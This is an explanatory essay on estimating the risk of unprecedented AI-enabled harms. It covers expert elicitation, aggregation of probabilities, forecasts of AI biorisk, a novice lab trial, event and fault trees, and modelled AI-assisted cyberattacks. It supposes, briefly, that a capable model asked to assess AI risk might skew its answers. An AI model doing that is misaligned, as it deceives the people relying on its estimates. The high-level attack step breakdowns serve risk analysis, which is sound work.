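The reef study followed a protocol called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". IDEA grew out of the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation devised in the 1950s. In a classic Delphi study, participants fill in questionnaires without talking to each other. A coordinator sends back a summary of their answers and reasons, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much or the experts agree. In IDEA, participants discuss their estimates with each other, normally give two rounds of estimates, and do not have to agree.

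Discussion helps experts share evidence and discover that they have read a question differently. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to choose emerging issues in biotechnology, cites research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate. Discussion also creates social pressure, which IDEA limits by keeping estimates anonymous in both rounds. A classic Delphi study avoids more of this pressure but relies on the coordinator to notice misunderstandings.

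Some protocols, such as the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, have experts meet in person and settle on a joint judgement. This is risky for a hazard with no historical record. Suppose three experts put the chance of an attack at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and the chair persuades them all to accept 1%. The official who receives that figure won't learn that one expert thought an attack ten times more likely, and will probably mistake the experts' agreement for knowledge.

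Researchers have begun to use these protocols for AI. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* describes an IDEA exercise on AI and the military with 33 participants from eight countries, who scored the importance of issues rather than the probability of events. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds IDEA's four questions into a Delphi study. Its experts infer what else an AI model could do, and how much it would help an attacker, from the hardest test tasks the model can solve. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) had language models take the role of the experts.

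### Three ways to combine three estimates

If the three experts keep their estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the analyst has to choose how to combine them. The arithmetic mean is 3.7%, and the median is 1%.

To take the geometric mean of odds, the analyst first converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 0.00100, 0.0101 and 0.111. The cube root of their product is 0.0104, which converts back to a probability of 1.03%. The table shows what happens when one expert gives a more extreme estimate.

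| Three estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 1.03% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 17% | 1% | 2.1% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.10% |

The highest estimate largely determines the arithmetic mean. If the most sceptical expert's estimate drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls tenfold. A single estimate of exactly zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero. The median stays at 1% throughout. It protects well against typing errors and cranks, but it also ignores the one expert who may know something the others don't.

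The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the three experts is right about the hazard and the official can't tell which, so each estimate has a one-in-three chance of being right. The case for the mean is strongest when the official is deciding how much to spend, because the expected loss rises in proportion to it. The median better describes what a typical expert thinks.

When an issuer revises an interim advisory, the arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities depends on whether it updates before or after averaging. Suppose new evidence, such as a successful attack on a simulated grid, multiplies every expert's odds by ten. Applying this factor to the mean raises it from 3.7% to 28%, while updating each expert's probability first and then averaging gives 21%. The median and the geometric mean of odds are both about 9% in either order.

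Real panels disagree enough for the choice between median and mean to matter. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) mostly concerns the answers of language models, but it also gives those of 1,321 AI researchers to the same question. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so someone could truthfully report either figure as their estimate. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

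### Cooke's classical model

These averages give equal weight to the best and worst judges on a panel. Roger Cooke's classical model (1991) gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) explains how the scoring works.

For each seed question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle value, and a 95% chance that it is below the high value. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. An expert is well calibrated if things happen about as often as the expert's probabilities imply, so over many questions, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in the four bins.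 With 20 questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

The analyst compares the actual share of answers in each bin, *s*, with the expected share, *p*, by calculating

*T* = 2 × 20 × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

where the sum runs over the four bins. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* this large or larger by bad luck. An expert with counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1 scores 1. An expert whose ranges are somewhat too narrow, with counts of 3, 7, 7 and 3, scores about 0.10. With counts of 5 in every bin, half of the true answers have fallen outside ranges that should contain 90% of them, and the score drops to about 0.00014.

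An expert could become well calibrated on most questions by giving enormous ranges, so the model also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but calibration usually affects it more. Even if the badly overconfident expert's informativeness score were five times that of the mildly overconfident expert, their weight would still be less than 1% of the mildly overconfident expert's. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst sets the cut-off where the combined panel scores best on the seed questions.

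Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies as evidence that weighting experts by performance can improve a panel's judgements. Some earlier evidence was weaker than it looked. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and a colleague compared ways of weighting experts using the weighting model's own scores, on the same seed questions that had set the weights. Such a comparison favours the model and doesn't show that the weights would help with other questions.

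Calleo lists other criticisms. The weights are sensitive to which seed questions the analyst picks. There is also a problem with the calibration score. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. The calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so an expert who understood it might gain by adjusting an answer away from what they believe.

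For AI hazards, the main difficulty is finding suitable seed questions. Jiang and colleagues preferred IDEA to Cooke's model partly because there are few known quantities to ask about for rare diseases. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) shows one way to choose seed questions for an unprecedented event. No member state had left the European Union before, so the facilitator asked the experts about past changes in food prices and used their answers to weight their forecasts of future changes.

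The organisers of an AI panel could use seed questions about how a new model had scored on an unpublished test, how many days criminals took to exploit a recently disclosed software flaw, or how many novices completed a laboratory task with a chatbot's help. The experts must not be able to look up the answers, so the organisers would need help from companies or from testing bodies such as AISI that hold unpublished results. They would also have to limit the number of questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that using more seed questions gives a better measure of each expert but takes more of their time.

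Good answers to such questions would show that an expert understands some of the steps towards a harm, but not that the expert can tell a 0.1% chance of a grid attack from a 1% chance. To test that directly, the organisers would need thousands of questions about events that rare, since only about one in a thousand of the events would happen.

Experts' errors on seed questions about AI would also tend to be correlated, because many of the answers depend on how fast AI is advancing. An expert who misjudged the overall pace could miss on nearly every question in the same direction. Calleo shows that such dependence makes well-calibrated experts look poorly calibrated. In some of his simulations, a test that should wrongly reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. Asking more questions helps only up to a point. In his model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least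 0.25, even an unlimited number of them provides no more information than about 15 independent ones.

### FRI's study of AI-enabled epidemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting panels and studies their accuracy, published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. FRI called it the largest study yet of expert views on how language models might help people use biological weapons. FRI recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory work.

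The panel estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people would occur in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%. At that rate, one such epidemic would occur about every 330 years.

FRI then asked for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if some other event happens first. The panel considered 13 things that AI might become able to do. One was to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. The median expert thought that if AI did this by early 2026, the probability of an epidemic in 2028 would be 1.5%, five times the baseline. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

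The panel also judged safeguards, this time assuming that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The median expert put the probability at 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

| Condition | Median expert's probability of the epidemic in 2028 |
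|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of orders | 0.4% |

So the panel expected safeguards to remove about 90% of the extra risk in the influenza scenario. The 0.4% figure is not an estimate of what safeguards would achieve if AI matched the virologists, because the experts reached that figure from a different starting point.

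The experts gave a lower forecast for an AI that had enabled half of the public to make influenza virus (1.25%) than for one that had only done well on a written test (1.5%). This is odd, because the first AI sounds more dangerous. With 46 experts, the difference may be noise, or the experts may have taken a high test score as a sign of broad ability in virology, well beyond influenza. Either way, the conditional forecasts look too rough to rank the scenarios.

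Soon after the survey, tests suggested that AI had already met the virology condition. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. FRI and SecureBio then compared o3 with the teams and found by April 2025 that it could match the best team. Most of the panel had not expected this until after 2030.

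The panel's error about dates also affects how to read its 0.3%. Write E for the epidemic and T for AI passing the test in time. Then

P(E) = P(E given T) × P(T) + P(E given not T) × P(not T).

With P(E) at 0.3% and P(E given T) at 1.5%, P(T) can't be more than 20%, and it reaches 20% only if an epidemic without T is impossible. If the probability of an epidemic without T was 0.2%, P(T) was about 8%. These figures are panel medians, so the arithmetic is only approximate, but it shows that the panel thought the condition unlikely to be met so soon when it gave the 0.3% baseline. Once AI had met the condition, 0.3% was no longer the panel's estimate of the current risk.

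It is less clear whether the answer then became 1.5%. An expert who expected AI to pass the test in the 2030s may have imagined an AI with many other abilities that o3 lacked. If the test turned out to be easier for AI than the experts had thought, passing it is weaker evidence of danger, and they might have lowered the 1.5% on learning what o3 was like. Experts who misjudged AI's progress by five years or more could also have overestimated or underestimated its effect on epidemics. An official could fairly have treated 0.3% as out of date and 1.5% as provisional until FRI asked the panel again.

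### A laboratory trial with novices

The panel had to guess whether an AI that answers virology questions well can help a beginner do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease.

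The main measure, chosen beforehand, was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P-value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

The trial does not show that AI had no effect, because so few people finished that a real effect could easily have gone undetected. Hong's team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that a trial with success rates as low as those observed would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, and a tripling about 73% of the time.

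Some of the other results favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% grew cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the tasks and did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it is their best estimate of the size of the effect. Given this estimate, a tenfold boost to beginners from the AI of mid-2025 is very unlikely, but a modest one is quite plausible.

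The participants' behaviour may help explain why high test scores did not lead to clear success. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Beginners may also miss a model's mistakes, whereas a trained virologist would notice them and ask again.

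FRI's study covers the whole path from an AI capability to an epidemic but consists entirely of opinions, whereas the trial measured what people did over a short part of that path. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. None was a trained biologist, and trained biologists might gain more from AI. The models used are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

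### How forecasters responded to the trial

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with measured results. Before the results came out, they asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

| Completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
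| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate. FRI's earlier panel had expected AI to take longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, while these forecasters overestimated how much it would help beginners in the lab. An official therefore can't correct expert forecasts about AI by assuming that they always err in the same direction.

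The virologists did worst despite knowing the most about the work, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. But there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

The forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage. They counted accidents as well as attacks, so whether such an event has ever happened depends partly on the disputed origin of Covid-19. The median was again 0.3%, though for a somewhat broader event than in the earlier study. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold gap between the quartiles.

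After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change is small for such a surprising result, but defensible, because beginners working alone are only one way an epidemic could start.

Parry and colleagues also did something close to what Cooke's model requires. They scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial and identified the most accurate fifth, 10 superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This group's median probability of the outbreak was 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards among those who answered again. Giving weight only to these top scorers would have excluded every virologist and produced a lower estimate of the risk. The weights would also have depended on 12 questions about a single trial, so a forecaster who misjudged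 how hard the laboratory work was would have got many of them wrong.

The researchers then asked the forecasters how a repeat of the trial with newer models would change their estimates. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group, the median probability of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. Trial results like these are closer to the feared harm than a written test score, so they are a better basis for revising a warning. The forecasters thought such results were unlikely soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% by 2030.

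The respondents' estimates of the outbreak risk were much closer together in the second survey. They had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so some may simply have moved their estimates towards the group's.

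## Probabilities built step by step from a model of the harm

Analysts can break a harm into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine the results, whereas the forecasters who put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% judged the whole event at once. Breaking the harm down helps because a harm that has never happened can consist of steps that happen often. For example, nobody has reported an AI system blacking out a region on its own, but criminals break into company networks every day, and testers can measure how well an AI model finds flaws in software.

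*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into two tasks. Scenario building sets out how a hazard leads to harm, and risk estimation assigns each scenario a likelihood and an amount of harm. An AI model's score on a capability test is only an input to the calculation, because it doesn't measure who would use the model or how well defended the target is.

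### Event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks

An event tree starts from a first event and branches wherever a later step can succeed or fail. Suppose someone sets an AI system to attack a power grid, and the attack needs four steps: entering the utility's office network, crossing into the network that controls the equipment, opening the circuit breakers, and locking the engineers out. If each step has a 30% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole attack has a 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, chance of success. At 50% per step, the chance is 6.3%. Two reasonable experts could easily differ between 30% and 50% for a step nobody has tried, and if they differ that much on all four steps, their estimates for the whole attack differ almost eightfold.

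A fault tree works backwards from the unwanted outcome to its possible causes and joins them with "and" or "or". Suppose the engineers lose control only if the main control room and its backup both fail. If each has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the other, the chance that both fail is 9%. If the attacker can get in through a stolen password or a software flaw, and each has a 30% chance of working, again independently, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09, or 51%. Engineers also use fault trees to find the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the disaster.

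Simple multiplication gives the wrong answer when steps share a cause. In the grid attack, every step depends on how skilled the AI system is. Suppose there is a 25% chance that it is highly skilled and succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and a 75% chance that it is not and succeeds 10% of the time. The average chance at each step is still 30%, but the chance of completing all four is

0.25 × 0.9⁴ + 0.75 × 0.1⁴ = 16.4%,

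about 20 times the 0.8% that comes from multiplying the averages. An AI system that has managed the first step is probably a skilled one, so its chance at the second step is 70%, not 30%. Experts should therefore estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. Multiplying those conditional probabilities gives the right answer even when the steps share a cause.

A Bayesian network shows the shared cause. Each uncertain quantity is a node, and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. In this example, a node for the AI system's skill would have arrows to all four steps. Analysts can also reason from effects back to causes. If the AI system gets into the office network, the probability that it is highly skilled rises from 25% to 75%, and the probability that it will complete the other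 three steps is 55%. An issuer could use such a network to revise an advisory when attackers complete an early step.

Analysts usually give each step a range instead of a single value. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each step from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range for the whole attack. Drawing the values separately makes the result look too certain if the experts have misjudged AI in general, because they will then be wrong about every step in the same direction. Suppose the true chance of each of the four steps is equally likely to be 30% or 50%. If the experts' errors all run the same way, the chance of the whole attack is either 0.8% or 6.3%. Separate draws produce each of those results in only one run in 16, and the rest fall in between.

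### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s, American officials wanted to know how likely a nuclear reactor was to melt down, an accident that "had never happened before", according to a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine, of the Atomic Energy Commission, led a three-year, $3 million project to find out. Because there were no meltdowns to count, their team worked through chains of component failures that might end in one and added up the probabilities. The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which an NRC booklet describes as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment.

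Some officials had doubted the method was ready. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, one of them, Hanauer, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the published study for its incomplete data, faulty calculations and unsound comparisons with other risks. The executive summary gave very low accident probabilities with far more confidence than the data justified.

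In 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis, which produced the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded that the error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated", as an NRC summary of their report puts it. Lewis told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, in *Nuclear Reactors*, that his group had nevertheless commended the methodology. After the review, the NRC disowned the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable, in a statement quoted by WISE International, a campaign group.

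Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* drew on the electricity industry's reviews of the study to argue that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. The industry had an interest in the first conclusion but not the second, which makes the finding of overconfidence more credible.

The NRC kept the method and tried to improve it. It published a draft successor study covering five power plants, and in June 1989 it formed a special committee to peer review the draft. The regulator now uses such assessments alongside engineering judgement. The precedent therefore supports the method more than it supports any particular overall probability. Reactor engineers also had advantages that AI analysts lack. They had blueprints, and many of the parts had failed often enough for engineers to count the failures.

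### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. For each one, they calculated the expected damage per year as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They did this first for a world where AI gives attackers no real help, and then for attackers with unrestricted access to AI of a given ability. Their most fully documented example is a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. They took its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics, and asked for the probability that each step would succeed if the one before it had. The table gives their estimates without AI, and its bottom row gives the product of each column. Of the 0.1%,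 6.4% and 43%, only the 6.4% is the researchers' own figure.

| Step | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Exploring the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
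| Controlling the malware remotely | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Sending the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting the victim's files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| All nine steps | 0.1% | 6.4% | 43% |

The errors in the estimates for each step may be related, because one mistaken belief about how well small businesses defend themselves could affect most of the steps. If the errors were unrelated, the steps would be extremely unlikely to all be at their low ends or all at their high ends, and the true range for the whole attack would be much narrower than 0.1% to 43%. Murray and colleagues partly allow for related errors in their simulations by taking all the values in a run from one expert, so that someone who is pessimistic about one step stays pessimistic about the others.

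With ten gangs each making 200 attempts a year, a 6.4% success rate and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the expected damage is $102 million a year. The researchers checked whether these figures were plausible by calculating the implied ransom income. It was about $210,000 per gang member before costs, or roughly $600 million a year when scaled up to all such criminals. That is not far from the $813 million that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, reported for 2024. This check is useful, but it is only possible because ransomware is common, and an unprecedented attack has no yearly total to compare with a model.

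Murray's team used two sets of test tasks to account for AI. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each set. They asked experts, in effect, how likely an attacker would be to succeed at each step with an AI model that could solve a given task and everything easier. The researchers used the answers to convert test results into success rates. Some of these conversions are weakly supported. For example, neither test covers ransom negotiations, so the researchers used Cybench for that step, though its cryptography puzzles give at best a weak indication of how hard a victim's files would be to recover.

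In the models, the best AI of October 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and AI able to solve every task in both tests would raise it further. In the ransomware example, the most likely chance of getting in rises from 60% to 66% with the AI of 2025 and to 77% with the stronger AI. The most likely damage with the AI of 2025 is $103 million a year, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. The small gap between this figure and the $102 million baseline does not measure AI's effect, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution with a much higher average.

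Two of the scenarios are attacks on electricity companies by highly capable state hackers. For a large utility, the estimates assume that 2025 AI gives little help with the sophisticated exploits required, but that AI able to solve every test task probably would help. AISI has since found that AI's cyber abilities are growing quickly, so the 2025 setting no longer describes current models. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

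Their method also works least well where there is no historical record. If no amateur has ever attacked the controls of a uranium-processing plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any effect of AI still gives zero. The analyst instead has to estimate the absolute number of future attackers with no record to base it on. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and say that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach. An attack on a grid by an AI system with no human behind it would be one. The analyst could use evidence about the individual steps of the attack, but would have no data on how often such a system would attempt it.

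### Language models as stand-in experts

Human estimates are slow and expensive to collect. For the ransomware scenario alone, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. Murray's team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

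The team had both human experts and a language model make estimates for the ransomware scenario. For the probabilities of individual steps, the language model's estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and at most 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together, and in some cases the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the language model's. Close agreement on the steps is therefore weak evidence that a language model can replace the panel.

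The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because all five were the same model. They sometimes predicted that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less, which makes no sense if it can also solve the easier ones. The humans made mistakes too. One gave the same answers for every task, and another gave a value a third of the baseline, which they had apparently overlooked.

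In two scenarios, including state espionage, access to 2025 AI appeared to reduce the damage. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which alone can lower an average. If an attack usually costs $1 million but has a one-in-20 chance of costing $100 million, its average cost is about $6 million. Without the rare case, the average falls to $1 million, even though no one has given a reason to think the attack is less harmful.

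*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, adds a concern about circularity, since these estimates come from the same kind of system whose dangers are in question. A more capable model might recognise that it was helping to assess AI risk and skew its answers. The paper also cites research in which language models favoured well-documented situations and different models gave inconsistent estimates. The bias towards well-documented situations is a particular drawback for hazards with no record.

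### Problems that more detail does not solve

Adding detail to a model creates more possible correlations to estimate. Five uncertain quantities form ten pairs, and ten quantities form 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence, even though an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the correlations requires more judgements, which can add as much uncertainty as they remove. Workshop participants doubted that very detailed models were worthwhile with such poor data.

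Most models also describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, although real defenders change their systems and attackers respond. The nine cyber models leave out improvements in defence, on the assumption that attackers adopt AI faster. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by some of the same researchers as the workshop paper, proposes a Bayesian network that includes defences. It is meant to estimate whether a threat has crossed a level at which authorities should act, for example by pausing an AI model's deployment or ordering an audit. But the arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so the network can't directly represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other. Its tables of probabilities also grow quickly, and a node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities.

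No one can compare a model of an unprecedented catastrophe with past catastrophes either, but Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of the model. For example, the laboratory trial with novices could have corrected a biological risk model's estimate of how much AI helps beginners, though not its estimate of how many people would attempt an attack. Comparing attackers who use AI with those who don't will also become harder as more criminals adopt it.

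The workshop participants favoured building several models with different structures. If the models give different total probabilities but all estimate that one safeguard reduces the risk more than another, an official can still choose between the safeguards. This agreement is weaker evidence if the models rely on the same experts or benchmarks, because they may share the same mistakes.

### Missing pathways

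A pathway that analysts overlook adds nothing to the total probability. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, complained that reactor risk assessments considered only damage to the core, although the used fuel in storage pools is also a serious hazard. More careful work on the core would not have corrected that omission. Detail can make the problem worse, because a reader who sees nine steps, each with its own range, may assume that the analysts have thought of everything. Analysts can overlook much more with AI systems than with a reactor, because people can use AI systems for almost anything.

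A model can omit some pathways to harm and exaggerate others, so its estimate isn't necessarily a lower bound, although participants in the 2026 workshop suggested that many AI risk models in effect give only that. Science Applications judged that the Reactor Safety Study's total was probably too high, regardless of what the study left out.

Errors within a pathway can also lower the total. Many experts hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%, so an analyst can shrink an estimate by dividing the same attack into more steps. Four steps at 70% each give a total of 24%, while eight give 6%. A model that allows only one try at each step is also biased low. An attacker with a 50% chance at a step has a 75% chance with two independent tries, and AI agents can easily try again.

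Supporters of decomposition reply that it exposes assumptions to criticism. Murray and colleagues published their numbers partly so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree. Someone who doubts the 6.4% can challenge the 50% for running malicious code with evidence about antivirus software. A bare 0.3% for an epidemic has no intermediate steps to challenge in this way. The reply also partly answers the objection about missing pathways, since critics can notice that fuel pools are absent from an assessment that lists what it covers. They couldn't tell whether a forecaster who gives a single number might have forgotten the pools as well.

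This only works if outsiders can follow the model. Lewis's group found the Reactor Safety Study so unclear that reviewers had trouble following its reasoning, which crippled many attempts at peer review. Critics also have to think of the missing pathway themselves. To help with this, PRA for AI, a project that adapts nuclear risk assessment, has assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and possible effects on society. Its developers admit that assessors may still miss unforeseen risks and that ready-made categories can narrow their thinking.

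The reply is more convincing when officials use a model to choose safeguards than when they use it to state a total probability. If a utility halves the chance of an attacker crossing from its office network to its control network, the modelled attack becomes half as likely, even if the analysts have missed other pathways, though attackers may switch to one of those. For a published total, analysts can at least add an entry for everything they have not modelled. If the modelled pathways come to 0.8% and experts put all the others at 1%, the total is about 1.8%, and readers can see that more than half of it is not based on a model.

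## Whether a number should be published at all

Few newspaper readers can tell how much of a printed percentage came from a model and how much from guesswork. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should give no weight to estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They object to officials acting on such estimates, which is what a public body expects when it prints one in an advisory. They accept the forecasts as research and have no objection in principle to putting probabilities on one-off events.

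### The case against extinction estimates

The argument starts from the principle that a state must justify its restrictions in terms reasonable people could accept, especially if a restriction hurts some people more than others. For example, a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download would mainly hurt the people and companies who build on them. A probability alone does not provide that justification. If two academics announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, anyone would ask for their evidence.

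Narayanan and Kapoor find no suitable reference class for extinction by AI, meaning a set of similar past events that a forecaster could count to answer a sceptic. People have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed large numbers of people. None of these shows whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it.

A tested theory could take the place of a historical record. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers can estimate how often one occurs by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how much dust would darken the skies and ruin harvests. AI forecasters have nothing comparable. Some have estimated how much computing a human-level AI would need from the number of computations in a human brain,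 but that number is uncertain and has no bearing on loss of control.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's past accuracy cannot make up for the lack of a historical record or a theory, because extinction by AI is too unlike anything forecasters have practised on. Predicting elections well, for example, does not show skill at predicting alien landings. They add that nobody can measure forecasting skill at very small probabilities. They conclude that governments should not use these estimates to justify restricting AI development, and should prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

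The estimates differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower.

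### How well the premises hold up

Narayanan and Kapoor demand a justification only from those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable rule for protecting liberty, but a government that decides against a restriction may also expose people to a danger they never accepted. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but leave their reasons for a later essay. As a reader commented below their essay, doubts about forecasting should apply to that claim too.

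Their premise about reference classes is a matter of degree, as they acknowledge. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that, on one view, every event is unique in some way, depending on how one defines its class. Past cases can at least set rough limits. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander observes that most technologies have not destroyed the world, which is a reason to start from a low probability for AI, though a higher one than for a new way of cracking walnuts. This reasoning can make 50% look too high, but it can't show whether 0.1% or 5% is closer, so the premise still counts against the figures that forecasters publish.

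The premise about theory is hard to fault for extinction. A further difficulty, raised in another comment below the essay, is that AI has no baseline without intervention. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact assuming nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, but AI companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a usable product. A published probability of an AI disaster therefore has to come with stated assumptions about what companies and governments will do in the meantime. AISI's phrase "on the current course" gives such an assumption, but only vaguely.

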